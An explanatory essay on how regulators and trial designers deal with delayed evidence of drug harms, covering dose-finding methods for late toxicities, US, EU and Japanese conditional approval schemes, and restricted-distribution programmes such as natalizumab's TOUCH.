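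Practice seems to vary most with repeated dosing. At a forum described in *The New First-in-Human EMA Guideline*, attendees asked whether every dose level needs sentinels and how long the other participants should wait, and reported different approaches. The protocol for *TRUE-1*, a trial of a snakebite treatment in Kenya, sets a wait of 24 hours after the sentinel's dose in one group and 72 hours in another. *Pharmacokinetics, safety, and tolerability of fosmanogepix IV to oral switch and multiple IV doses* describes a more cautious design, in which the sentinels in the first two groups completed all seven days of treatment before the others began. Unlike a wait of 24 or 72 hours, that design could have revealed a reaction on day five before the others started.

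### Choosing a dose while results are pending

Cancer trials often involve much longer delays. The first trials usually enrol patients and look for the highest dose with an acceptable rate of serious toxicity, perhaps 25%. Investigators record whether each patient has a serious toxicity within a chosen observation window. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* explains that pausing enrolment until every outcome is known makes a trial long and expensive, while ignoring late toxicities can lead investigators to choose a harmful dose. Even with a 28-day window and one new patient a week, three earlier outcomes can still be pending when the fifth patient arrives.

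*Sequential designs for phase I clinical trials with late-onset toxicities* (Cheung and Chappell, 2000) proposed a way to keep enrolling while earlier patients are still being observed. Its time-to-event continual reassessment method builds on an older method, which starts with a guess at the toxicity rate of each dose, updates all the guesses as results arrive, and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target. The newer method also uses data from patients who are partway through the observation window. A toxicity counts in full as soon as it happens, and a patient without toxicity counts in proportion to the share of the window completed.

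This weight follows from assuming that toxicities are equally likely to appear at any time during the window. If p is the probability of toxicity within the window, half of the toxicities should have appeared halfway through, so the chance that a patient has had none so far is 1 − p/2. With a share w of the window complete, that chance is 1 − wp.

Suppose a trial uses a 12-week window and enrols one patient every two weeks, all on the middle of three doses. When the seventh patient arrives, the first six joined 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 weeks ago. The third had a serious toxicity in week 5, and the others have had none. The probability of these results is proportional to

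p × (1 − p)(1 − 5p/6)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3)(1 − p/6),

which is highest when p is about 28%.

To estimate the other two doses, the method needs a model that links them. Suppose the initial guesses were 10%, 20% and 35%. A common choice is to raise all three to the same power, picked to fit the data. A power of about 0.8 turns 20% into 28%, and turns the other two guesses into 16% and 43%. The target is 25%, so the seventh patient receives the middle dose. (A real trial would usually add a prior distribution, so that one early toxicity would not shift the estimates so much.)

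The next table compares this with two cruder ways of treating the four patients whose outcomes are pending.

| Pending patients | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose | Next patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 8% | 17% | 31% | High dose |
| Count by share of window completed | 16% | 28% | 43% | Middle dose |
| Leave out | 37% | 50% | 64% | Low dose |

Leaving out patients who are still within the 12-week observation period makes the drug look more dangerous than it is, because a toxicity is counted as soon as it occurs but a patient counts as safe only after completing all 12 weeks. Counting these patients as safe makes the drug look safer than it is.

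### If the harm comes later than expected

The weights are reliable only if the assumption about when toxicities appear is correct. If toxicities always appeared in week 11, a patient in week 6 would count as half a safe patient while providing no information. *Practical modifications to the time to event continual reassessment method* warns that the method raises doses too aggressively when patients enrol quickly and toxicities come late. One remedy, proposed in *Monitoring late onset toxicities in phase I trials*, is to pause enrolment whenever the predicted risk to the next patients is too high.

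Now suppose the true delay is longer than the window. A dose harms half of the patients who receive it, always in week 16, and the trial again enrols one patient every two weeks. By the time the first toxicity can appear, eight patients have joined. The method counts them as equivalent to 5.5 patients without toxicity, although none of them has been in the trial long enough to provide any evidence. With no toxicities on record, the method would probably have raised the dose already. With weekly enrolment, the count would be 10.5. When the toxicities appear, they fall outside the 12-week window, so those patients remain on record as safe unless the investigators change their definition.

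If a trial aims for a 25% toxicity rate within its observation window, but only half of all toxicities appear in that time, it will settle on a dose that eventually harms 50% of patients. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* cites a pooled analysis of 576 melanoma patients who took the cancer drug nivolumab, in which the median time to onset, including mild cases, was 5.0 weeks for skin problems and 15.1 weeks for kidney problems. The traditional 28-day window would have missed at least half of the skin cases, and even a 12-week window would have missed at least half of the kidney cases.

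Investigators can choose a longer observation window, but then they have to decide how much to count patients who have completed only part of it. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a trial that combined radiotherapy with an experimental drug for head and neck cancer and watched for toxicity for 52 weeks, a long window for a dose-finding trial. A patient without toxicity counted as 60% of a fully observed patient after eight weeks and 80% after twelve. Weighting in proportion to time would have given 23% at twelve weeks. The higher weight makes sense if about 80% of the year's toxicities appear in the first twelve weeks. If only 40% do, each patient without toxicity at that point counts for twice as much as they should.

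## Approving a drug on condition that later data arrive

Under conditional approval, regulators allow a drug onto the market before all the evidence is in, much as a dose-finding trial goes ahead while some patients' outcomes are still pending. The United States, the European Union and Japan each have their own scheme. In all three, the missing evidence is mostly about whether the drug works. Companies design the follow-up studies to answer that question, so anything they learn about late harm is largely a by-product.

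### The United States: approval until withdrawal

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted accelerated approvals since 1992, originally in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. The scheme covers serious conditions, usually those with few treatments. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a drug can qualify through its effect on a surrogate endpoint if the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict that patients will live longer or feel better. Tumour shrinkage is a common surrogate. The company does not have to show the benefit to patients at the start. Unlike the early markers that can shorten a trial, a surrogate need not yet have been shown to predict the final outcome.

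The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval into an ordinary one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the drug, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. The drug stays on sale until the FDA or the company ends the approval, and the scheme sets no limit on how many patients can take it.

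The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In the original trial, 37% of women on the drug delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA accepted the reduction in early births as a surrogate for the real goal, healthier babies. A confirmatory trial was already recruiting, but it didn't finish until 2018. The results, published in 2019, covered about 1,700 women and showed neither fewer early births nor healthier babies. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, but the manufacturer contested this, and a public hearing was held two years later. Makena stayed on sale until the approval ended in April 2023, twelve years after it was granted and about four years after the trial results came out.

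Congress reformed the scheme in December 2022, largely because of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA had approved in 2021 on evidence so uncertain that three of its outside advisers resigned. Congress was also concerned about slow trials. According to Crowell & Moring, some companies had not enrolled any patients, or even settled on a protocol, more than a year after approval.

The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or by a set date afterwards. It can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, as FDA Law Blog describes, and can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval if a company does not pursue them diligently. Companies must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. The first results look good. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* notes that ten of the 11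 new drugs with accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or complete at the time. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease.

It is less clear how much the reform would have helped with Makena. Its confirmatory trial was under way before approval and still took most of a decade. A faster withdrawal procedure might have saved a couple of years at the end. After the reform, an accelerated approval still lasts until someone withdraws it.

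### How often the evidence arrives

*30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports the scheme, covers the 344 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted between 1992 and 2024. Of these, 189 had become full approvals, 45 had been withdrawn, and 110 were still pending. Most of the pending approvals were recent, but 23 were more than five years old. For cancer drugs, *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* gives a median of 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal, so approvals that failed tended to stay conditional for longer than those that succeeded. In a recent case, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA ended one of the lung cancer drug's approved uses in September 2026, after a confirmatory trial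 failed to show longer survival.

Confirmatory trials have often been late. One study looked at 177 follow-up requirements for drug uses approved between 2012 and 2021, according to the medical news site HCPLive. Companies missed the agreed date for more than half of them, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In 2022 the US government's inspector general found that 104 drugs had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that trials for 35 of those drugs were behind their original schedule.

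More recent figures are better. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano counted 24 overdue requirements in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, though the longest delay was 59 months. The inspector general counted drugs, whereas Dardouri and DiStefano counted requirements, so comparing the two figures does not show how much the reform achieved. Even a short delay can matter when many people are eligible for a drug. One overdue trial concerned adagrasib, a lung cancer drug that might suit 34,000 to 36,000 Americans.

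Conversion to full approval also seems to have become faster. *Trends and postmarketing outcomes of accelerated approvals* reports a median of 45.9 months in 1992–2014 and 33.6 months in 2015–2025. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the pipeline problem that arose with patients also applies to drugs. A drug approved in 2023 can count toward the second figure only if it converted within about two years, since slower ones are still pending.

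Conversion to regular approval also doesn't always mean that a drug has been shown to help patients live longer or better. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63% of them (about 29), but only 43% (about 20) had been shown to lengthen or improve patients' lives. At least nine conversions therefore rested on other evidence, often the length of time before the cancer grew, which is itself a surrogate. Fierce Pharma's *'Most' cancer meds approved under FDA's accelerated pathway couldn't prove survival benefit* reports that 44% of conversions were based on this measure.

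Defenders of the scheme argue that patients also die while waiting for better evidence. Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025) reports that patients typically get access about three years earlier. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 US patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months each, which is a lot for people with advanced cancer. On this view, a withdrawal rate between 10% and 20% is acceptable, because if every accelerated approval turned out well, the FDA would probably be asking for too much evidence at the start.

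This is a reason to take the risk, but not to leave the result unknown for years. Someone who starts an unproven drug in its sixth year on sale faces much the same uncertainty as someone who started in the first, even though a prompt trial would have resolved it. Sometimes the confirmatory trial is never finished. Biogen ended its trial of Aduhelm with about 1,000 patients enrolled and discontinued the drug.

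Companies sometimes have a fair excuse for finishing confirmatory trials late. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not receive it, and recruitment is especially hard for rare diseases. But *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 converted approvals and found that the drugs with the greatest benefit tended to complete their trials soonest. Large effects take less time to demonstrate, so a slow trial does not prove that the company stalled. It is still a bad sign for a patient deciding whether to take the drug, because the benefit may be small.

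Tighter rules on accelerated approval would not affect many of the approvals based on surrogate endpoints. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, describes a study of the FDA's approvals for adult cancers over two decades. Most were ordinary approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints, and an ordinary approval does not automatically oblige the company to confirm the benefit later.

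### The European Union: renewal every year

The European Union has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* counts 89 by the end of 2023, nearly half of them granted in the preceding four years. The scheme is open to drugs for life-threatening or seriously debilitating diseases, rare diseases, and emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic.

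*A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* sets out the four tests a drug must pass. Its benefits must outweigh its risks on the available data, the company must be likely to provide full data later, the drug must meet an unmet medical need, and the benefit of having it immediately must exceed the risk from the missing data. The last test requires regulators to weigh uncertainty explicitly, much as Eichler and colleagues recommend. If the drug passes, the company receives a list of "specific obligations", each with a deadline. Once it has fulfilled them, it can obtain a standard authorisation.

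A conditional authorisation lasts one year and expires unless the company renews it, so regulators do not have to build a case for withdrawal to end it. As in the United States, the scheme does not limit the number of patients.

Yearly renewal usually comes long before the required data are due. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* studied 26 cancer drugs with a total of 35 obligations, most of them to run large comparative trials. The median time from approval to the last deadline was 3.95 years, and for nine of the drugs it was more than five years. A typical drug therefore comes up for renewal three times before its final results are due. At those renewals, regulators can ask whether the trial is recruiting on schedule, but they cannot yet know whether the drug works. Renewal is therefore mainly a check on progress, which is still useful because American trials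 have often fallen behind.

Some of the European obligations do cover long-term outcomes. *Addressing Efficacy Uncertainties in Expedited Programs for Gene Therapy Products* reports that the obligations for three haemophilia treatments consisted mainly of extended follow-up, which at least keeps patients under observation when a late harm could appear.

### Japan: a fixed term

Since 2014, Japan has offered conditional and time-limited approval for regenerative products, which include living cells and gene therapies. *Country-specific regulation and international standardization of cell-based therapeutic products* lists the legal criteria. The product must be variable by nature, as living cells are. Regulators must be able to presume that it works, and it must not appear seriously harmful in relation to its expected benefit. The approval lasts at most seven years, during which the company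 must study the product in use and apply again for full approval. Regulators relied on little evidence when they presumed that the first products approved this way worked.

HeartSheet was a sheet of the patient's own muscle cells, which surgeons attached to a failing heart. *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial behind HeartSheet's 2015 approval had seven patients and no control group. The heart's pumping function stayed the same in five patients and worsened in the other two. The manufacturer, Terumo, had five years to provide data on at least 60 treated patients and 120 controls. *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand* reports that Terumo had recruited fewer than ten patients halfway through that period and then received three more years.

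Terumo submitted data on 49 treated patients and 102 controls. The product had neither delayed deaths from heart disease nor improved the heart's pumping function. The health ministry refused full approval in July 2024, and Terumo stopped sales the next day, almost nine years after the original approval. Hakariya and colleagues consider this a fair final review of a product that perhaps should never have been on sale. Each treatment had cost about $99,000, which public insurance covered at least in part.

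Collategene, a gene therapy for severe artery disease in the legs, started with better evidence. In a small randomised trial, ulcers improved in all 11 treated patients who had them, compared with two of five on placebo. It received a five-year approval in 2019, but data from ordinary use did not reproduce the trial's results. The company withdrew its application for full approval, and the 2019 approval ended in June 2024.

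Stemirac, an infusion of the patient's own bone marrow cells for recent spinal cord injuries, may be the first success. *脊髄損傷の再生医療製品「ステミラック注」、本承認を部会が了承 条件・期限付き承認から初* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that a ministry panel endorsed full approval on 15 October 2026, a stage no earlier conditionally approved product had reached. In the original trial, 12 of 13 patients improved, but there was no control group, so it was hard to tell how many would have improved without treatment. The follow-up plan compared 90 treated patients with 179 others. Neither the ministry nor the manufacturer had published the results when the panel made its decision in private.

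In March 2026, Japan granted seven-year approvals to two treatments made from reprogrammed stem cells, which are adult cells returned to a state from which they can grow into almost any tissue. ReHeart is a sheet of heart muscle cells for severe heart failure, and Amchepry is a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which surgeons implant nerve cells in the brain. Doctors performed the first ReHeart operation under public insurance in September, at a price of 53.2 million yen. In October, a patient received Amchepry for the first time since its approval.

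厚生労働省's *再生医療等製品３品目の条件及び期限付き承認について* (2026), a set of slides from Japan's health ministry, explains the reasoning. Two of eight ReHeart patients improved on the main measure, pumping function. The ministry also considered other measures, such as exercise capacity, which had risen substantially in four patients after a year. It argued that such improvements do not happen by themselves in a disease that only gets worse. For Amchepry, movement scores improved in four of six patients, three of them by clearly more than placebos had achieved in earlier research. An orthopaedic surgeon quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *World's first approval of iPS cell therapies for commercial use* calls the evidence "very limited", since it comes from seven or eight patients per product, one or two years of follow-up and no randomised controls. The regulators could reasonably reply that it is stronger than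 the evidence for HeartSheet, although that evidence was weak.

These two products also carry a recognised risk of slow harm, because reprogrammed cells might form tumours. The manufacturers screen out unconverted cells, and tests in mice for up to a year found no tumours. Until the ministry rules on full approval, ReHeart's manufacturer must collect data on everyone who receives it. The target is 75 patients, with heart scans after six and twelve months. Amchepry's main trial will follow 35 patients for about two years. If no tumours appear during follow-up, the true rate over that period could still be about 4% for ReHeart and 8% for Amchepry.

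Very few people will be at risk in the meantime, mostly for practical reasons. Amchepry's manufacturer has to grow new cells for each operation, and the ministry expects a follow-up survey of only 90 to 130 patients beyond the trial. Both approvals restrict use to suitably equipped hospitals and experienced doctors. Neither sets a maximum number of patients, and a mass-produced drug would not have the same practical limits.

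Japan has also begun to reduce the profit companies can make from selling unproven products. In November 2025, a government panel backed halving a profit component in the prices of these products, and new pricing rules followed in January, according to article titles listed in Pharma Japan's *Chuikyo Agrees to Vet Conditional Scheme for Regenerative Medicine*. An industry group warned that this could discourage research. The change may still be sensible, because a company that earns full price from the first day has less reason to gather the remaining evidence quickly.

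### Permission that lapses

Under the American scheme, a drug stays on sale unless the regulator acts to withdraw it. The regulator has to gather evidence, start proceedings and face objections from patients who believe the drug is helping them and from the company, which keeps earning money in the meantime. If permission lapses unless renewed, the company has to show that the drug works, rather than the regulator having to show that it does not. This gives the company a strong incentive to finish its studies on time.

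A deadline may take a good drug off the market because its trial recruited slowly. Regulators are understandably reluctant to let that happen, which weakens the deadline. HeartSheet, for example, was given three extra years. A product can also stay on sale past its deadline if the company applies on time. HeartSheet's extended deadline was September 2023, but the product remained on sale until the ministry refused it ten months later. The deadline did force Terumo to apply and the ministry to decide.

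If the FDA had approved Makena for seven years, Japan's maximum, the term would have ended in February 2018, before the confirmatory trial was complete. The FDA would probably have extended it. A three-year extension, like HeartSheet's, would have ended in February 2021, two years before the approval actually ended but nearly two years after the trial's results were known. A shorter extension, tied to the date of the results, would have ended the approval sooner.

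Even a strict deadline helps against slow harms only if it falls late enough for them to appear. Suppose 10,000 people a year start taking a conditionally approved drug, and it seriously injures 1 in 100 of them five years later. After three years, a confirmatory trial shows that the drug works. The company has now met every condition, so the regulator grants full approval on schedule, with no expiry date. By then 30,000 people have started treatment and about 300 of them will be injured, but none of those injuries has appeared.

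To protect against this harm, the approval would have to remain temporary for more than five years, with continued follow-up of the first users and a limit on new ones. Even then, expiry would not help people already treated. In Amchepry's trial, the implanted cells were still alive in all six assessed patients after two years, and they would remain in the brain if the approval lapsed.

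## Restricting who may prescribe and receive a drug

Doctors can usually prescribe a conditionally approved drug as freely as any other. Under restricted distribution, only certified doctors may prescribe the drug, only certified pharmacies may dispense it, and only enrolled patients may receive it. Someone checks that the conditions are met before each supply. In the United States, these rules are part of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety programme that the FDA can require for a drug with serious risks.

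### Checks before every dose

The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) Document TYRUKO (natalizumab-sztn) REMS Program* (2023) sets out the rules for Tyruko, a near-copy of natalizumab, which treats multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease. Natalizumab sometimes leads to progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that usually kills or severely disables the patient. Doctors must study the training materials and register before prescribing Tyruko. They must then explain the risk to each patient and enrol them. The patient cannot have a first infusion until the manufacturer has received the enrolment form. Wholesalers may deliver only to certified pharmacies and infusion centres.

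Before each infusion, staff at the centre confirm that the patient's authorisation is still valid and go through a checklist of symptoms and risk factors. They send the checklist to the manufacturer within one working day, even if they decide not to give the drug. The doctor sees the patient after three months, after six months and then every six months. At each six-monthly visit, the doctor decides whether treatment should continue and reports the decision. Authorisation lapses after 183 days unless the manufacturer has received a new form. When treatment ends, the doctor reports on the patient's condition immediately and again six months later.

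Like European conditional authorisations, Tyruko's authorisation lapses without renewal. It lapses separately for each patient, just when that patient's doctor has new information, rather than for the whole drug at once. The rules do not limit the total number of patients.

Some of these programmes cover drugs whose harms are already well understood. Doctors have known for decades that thalidomide, which is now used to treat the blood cancer multiple myeloma, causes severe birth defects. Pharmacies cannot dispense it to a patient who could become pregnant until a negative pregnancy test is confirmed. OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FDA told the makers of thalidomide and two related drugs to simplify their programmes. Some patients will be able to test at home, and women who cannot become pregnant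 will no longer have to complete a survey every six months. Pregnancy tests will still be required as often as before. It is fairly easy to tell which requirements protect anyone when a harm is this well understood, but it was not easy for natalizumab in 2006.

### Natalizumab's withdrawal and return

Natalizumab keeps immune cells out of the brain, where they would otherwise attack the insulation around nerve fibres. It can also keep out the cells that control the JC virus. More than half of adults probably carry this virus without symptoms, but if it becomes active in the brain, it causes PML.

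The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004. *Risk of Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy in Multiple Sclerosis Patient Treated With Natalizumab* (Vivekanandan, Abubacker and colleagues, 2021) notes that the approval relied on one-year results from two trials, which were meant to last at least two years and had about 2,100 participants in total. The manufacturer, Biogen, suspended sales in February 2005. By then, doctors had found progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) in two participants in one of the trials and in a patient with Crohn's disease (Kawamoto, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2012, *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*). Two of the three died.

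PML symptoms begin an average of 28 months after the first dose, according to *Progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, a guide for neurologists, so one-year results were unlikely to reveal the danger. The warning came three months after approval only because doctors were still monitoring the trial participants, who had started the drug long before the first customers. If the trials had stopped at one year, the first cases would probably have appeared among customers a year or two later.

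The FDA allowed natalizumab back in June 2006, after a review of everyone who had taken it in trials found no further cases of PML. The drug was unusually effective, having reduced relapses by 68% compared with placebo in one of the two trials. *Updates and advances in multiple sclerosis neurotherapeutics* gives the estimated risk of PML at the time as 1 in 1,000. Three cases at that rate imply about 3,000 treated patients, so the true risk could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per 1,000, and higher with longer treatment.

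American patients could now get natalizumab, which Biogen sells as Tysabri, only through a restricted programme called TOUCH, with rules much like Tyruko's. Pink Sheet's *Biogen Seeks Tysabri Magic TOUCH Again* (2009) reports that Biogen developed the programme to save the drug from permanent withdrawal. The FDA also recommended natalizumab mainly for the patients with most to gain, those whose disease was very active or who had done badly on other treatments.

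### What years of use revealed

Doctors had identified only three new cases of PML by 2008, according to *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*, but the total was 42 by March 2010 and 566 by June 2015. MDedge's *Algorithm may help cut PML risk* gives the FDA's count for April 2011, and Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012) analysed the cases up to the end of February 2012 in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*. The 2017 figures come from *Melanoma complicating treatment with natalizumab for multiple sclerosis* (Sabol, Noxon and colleagues, 2017).

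| Date | Confirmed cases worldwide | Patients treated | Cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 102 | 82,732 | 1.2 |
| February 2012 | 212 | 99,571 | 2.1 |
| June 2015 | 566 | about 143,000 | 4.0 |
| March 2017 | 714 | about 170,000 | 4.2 |

(The patient numbers for 2015 and 2017 follow from the other two columns.)

Between April 2011 and February 2012, the number of patients treated with natalizumab rose by a fifth, while the number of cases more than doubled. Patients who started during those ten months had little time to fall ill, so nearly all of the 110 new cases must have been in people who were already taking the drug. In April 2011, natalizumab still looked about as risky as the 2006 estimate had suggested, largely because so many of its users had not yet taken it long enough to fall ill.

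These patients were better off than users of the joint tablet, because the risk of PML grows with continued treatment. Stopping in time protects them, although not immediately. The Malta Medicines Authority's *TYSABRI (natalizumab) Treatment Discontinuation Form* (2026) warns patients that the risk continues for up to six months after the last dose. Deciding every six months whether to continue treatment therefore makes sense.

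But doctors needed to know which patients should stop. Bloomgren and colleagues compared patients by length of treatment, previous use of immunosuppressants (drugs that weaken the immune system), and whether their blood contained antibodies to the JC virus, a sign of past infection. *Presymptomatic Diagnosis with MRI and Adequate Treatment Ameliorate the Outcome* (Lindå and von Heijne, 2013) gives the results. Among antibody-positive patients in their first two years of treatment who had not taken immunosuppressants, there were 0.56 cases per 1,000 (margin of error 0.36 to 0.83). Among antibody-positive patients in their third or fourth year who had taken immunosuppressants, there were 11.1 per 1,000 (8.3 to 14.5), or about 1 in 90.

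For antibody-negative patients, the estimated risk of PML with natalizumab was at most 0.09 per 1,000. The estimate rests on 54 patients who had given blood before they developed PML, all of whom tested positive. About 55% of people with multiple sclerosis are positive, so the chance that all 54 were positive by coincidence is essentially zero. Supposing that one of the 54 had been negative gives an estimate of about 0.09. The rule of three would allow roughly three times as much, which is still very low.

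In 2012, there were too few data to estimate the risk after four years of treatment. *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* (Krajnc, Bsteh and colleagues, 2022) cites later estimates covering six years. The cumulative risk was 2.7% for antibody-positive patients who had previously taken immunosuppressants, 1.7% for those who had not, and 0.007% for antibody-negative patients. Previous immunosuppressant use was therefore associated with a higher risk, but the difference was much smaller than that between antibody-positive and antibody-negative patients.

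The risk also depends on the amount of antibody. Glenn, Berger and McEntire (2025), in *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, cite a risk of 1 in 855 for patients with an antibody index above 1.5, rising to 1 in 113 after two to four years of treatment. The initial risk they cite for antibody-positive patients with a lower index is 1 in 5,882.

A negative result can change. In one study that Glenn and colleagues describe, 10.9% of patients who first tested negative became positive during treatment, and the test also misses about 2.5% of infections. Doctors therefore repeat it about every six months. Results can also depend on which test doctors use. When 39 patients switched to Tyruko, which comes with a different test, the share who tested positive rose from 13% to 52%, probably because of the different test rather than new infections. A second study found better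 agreement between the two tests, about 86%.

### How much of this came from TOUCH

TOUCH contributed less to these discoveries than one might expect. The first three cases came from trials. The later counts are worldwide, but TOUCH covers only the United States. Bloomgren and colleagues used reports from ordinary use, clinical studies and an independent Swedish registry. Some of these reports presumably came through TOUCH, but its records alone could not have produced the antibody finding. That finding depended on stored blood, and TOUCH did not require antibody tests.

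A requirement to store a blood sample from every new patient might have revealed the marker sooner. Doctors already knew in 2006 that the JC virus causes PML, so the requirement would not have taken much foresight. If 55% of patients have antibodies to the virus, the chance that the first ten people with PML would all have them by coincidence is about 1 in 400. There had been 42 cases by March 2010. Researchers would still have needed a reliable antibody test, but they could then have used it on stored blood from all the earlier cases.

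TOUCH was probably better at making sure that cases were counted at all. *Multiple sclerosis, natalizumab, and PML*, an early review, judged that doctors were finding nearly all cases and partly credited compulsory reporting in the United States. But other parts of the world also had strict monitoring, so it is hard to say how much TOUCH added.

The clearest finding from TOUCH's own database concerns the time between infusions. Patients normally receive natalizumab every four weeks, but some doctors had begun to wait longer. Researchers compared patients on the two schedules, and repeated the analysis in 2018 with 4,888 more patients. *Controversies in neuroimmunology* reports that longer intervals were associated with a 94% lower risk of PML under one definition and an 88% lower risk under another. PML is so rare that a small trial could not have detected this difference, but the database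 could reveal it because it recorded infusion dates for tens of thousands of people.

Doctors chose who would wait longer between doses, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The meta-analysis *Safety and efficacy of extended versus standard interval dosing of natalizumab* found no significant difference in PML risk. Its estimate was very imprecise, ranging from a 76% reduction to a nearly fivefold increase, but it fits poorly with a reduction as large as 94%. Longer intervals might also only postpone PML, and ruling that out would take years of further follow-up.

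TOUCH was much worse at investigating a harm it wasn't designed to track. Sabol and colleagues looked into melanoma, a skin cancer, after a patient on natalizumab developed it in an unusual place. They found 95 American reports in the FDA's database of side effects. Only 14 came entirely from TOUCH, and these typically contained two of the eight clinical details the researchers wanted, compared with four in reports that combined TOUCH data with another source. It is uncertain whether natalizumab causes melanoma, but TOUCH had contact with every American patient twice a year and could have helped to settle the question if its forms had included more questions about cancer, which Sabol and colleagues recommended adding. The Tyruko enrolment form now includes an instruction for doctors to report malignancies, but compulsory follow-up still ends six months after treatment, which is too soon to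 detect many cancers.

Competition has made the record-keeping harder. Biogen and Sandoz, which makes Tyruko, run separate programmes and must share a patient's history when the patient switches. In July 2026, the FDA changed Sandoz's reporting date to measure PML accurately across all versions of the drug. Natalizumab's restrictions remain in force 20 years after the drug returned to the market.

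### The missing antibody requirement

In *The TOUCH program and natalizumab*, the neurologist Avasarala (2016) calls the lack of compulsory antibody testing a fundamental flaw. Avasarala had seen patients stay in the programme without a test or a reported result. The six-monthly form included a question about antibody status, but doctors could renew the authorisation without having ordered the test. Nobody knew whether any of the 635 PML cases confirmed by March 2016 had involved such patients, and outside researchers had no case database to check.

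The FDA's 2023 rules for Tyruko still do not require an antibody test before treatment. Doctors are instructed to assess each patient's risk factors, and the enrolment form lists antibodies among them, but authorisation depends on whether the manufacturer receives the right forms. A positive result does not settle whether to treat, since a patient with severe multiple sclerosis might reasonably accept a 1.7% risk over six years. This supports letting positive patients continue, but it is a weak argument for letting them continue without knowing their status. Avasarala proposed making only testing and reporting compulsory, leaving the decision about treatment to the patient and doctor.

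Glenn and colleagues say excluding all antibody-positive patients would virtually eliminate the risk of PML, but it would also deny the drug to more than half of people with multiple sclerosis.

### When restrictions end

In 2025, the FDA ended two well-known restricted programmes. The first was for clozapine, an antipsychotic for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. Clozapine can severely reduce the white blood cells that fight infection, and the resulting infections can be fatal. Under the REMS, prescribers had to report blood counts before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. The FDA stopped expecting people to comply in February, after a long advocacy effort, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS* (2025). It formally removed the programme in June.

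The FDA (2025) found that the danger from clozapine is greatest in the first 18 weeks and never reaches zero, and it still recommends regular blood tests. But doctors understood the risk far better than they had when the drug was approved in 1989. Drawing on 20 years of data from several health systems, the agency concluded that the label and a patient guide were now enough. Its outside advisers generally agreed that monitoring should continue but that compulsory paperwork and training were unnecessary. Patients and carers had also testified that the programme sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

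The second decision concerned CAR-T therapies, which use a cancer patient's own immune cells, altered in a laboratory to attack the cancer. They can cause neurological problems and a dangerous surge of inflammatory signals like the one in the TGN1412 trial. Since the first approval in 2017, hospitals had needed special certification and immediate access to a drug that treats the surge. In June 2025, the FDA dropped both requirements for six products because specialists had become experienced at managing the reactions and reports of them had remained stable (FDA, 2025). Patients now have to stay near a treatment centre for two weeks, down from four (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA eliminates REMS for approved CAR-T therapies*).

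Both programmes guarded mainly against harms that appear early. Doctors can learn to manage an early reaction within a few years, because they see the results of their decisions quickly. CAR-T therapies may also cause second cancers, and the FDA kept its precautions against these, still requiring manufacturers to run studies that follow patients for 15 years after treatment. Regulators can therefore end restrictions on who may give a treatment while continuing follow-up, which is the precaution worth keeping longest for slow harms.

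### Costs and results

Restricted programmes take a lot of work. Treating one patient with natalizumab every four weeks requires 13 checklists and two renewal forms a year. If a renewal form is late, the patient cannot receive the next infusion until the form arrives. A short delay probably does little harm, since infusions every six weeks seem to control the disease about as well as infusions every four. But multiple sclerosis can return forcefully when treatment stops, so a long delay could be serious.

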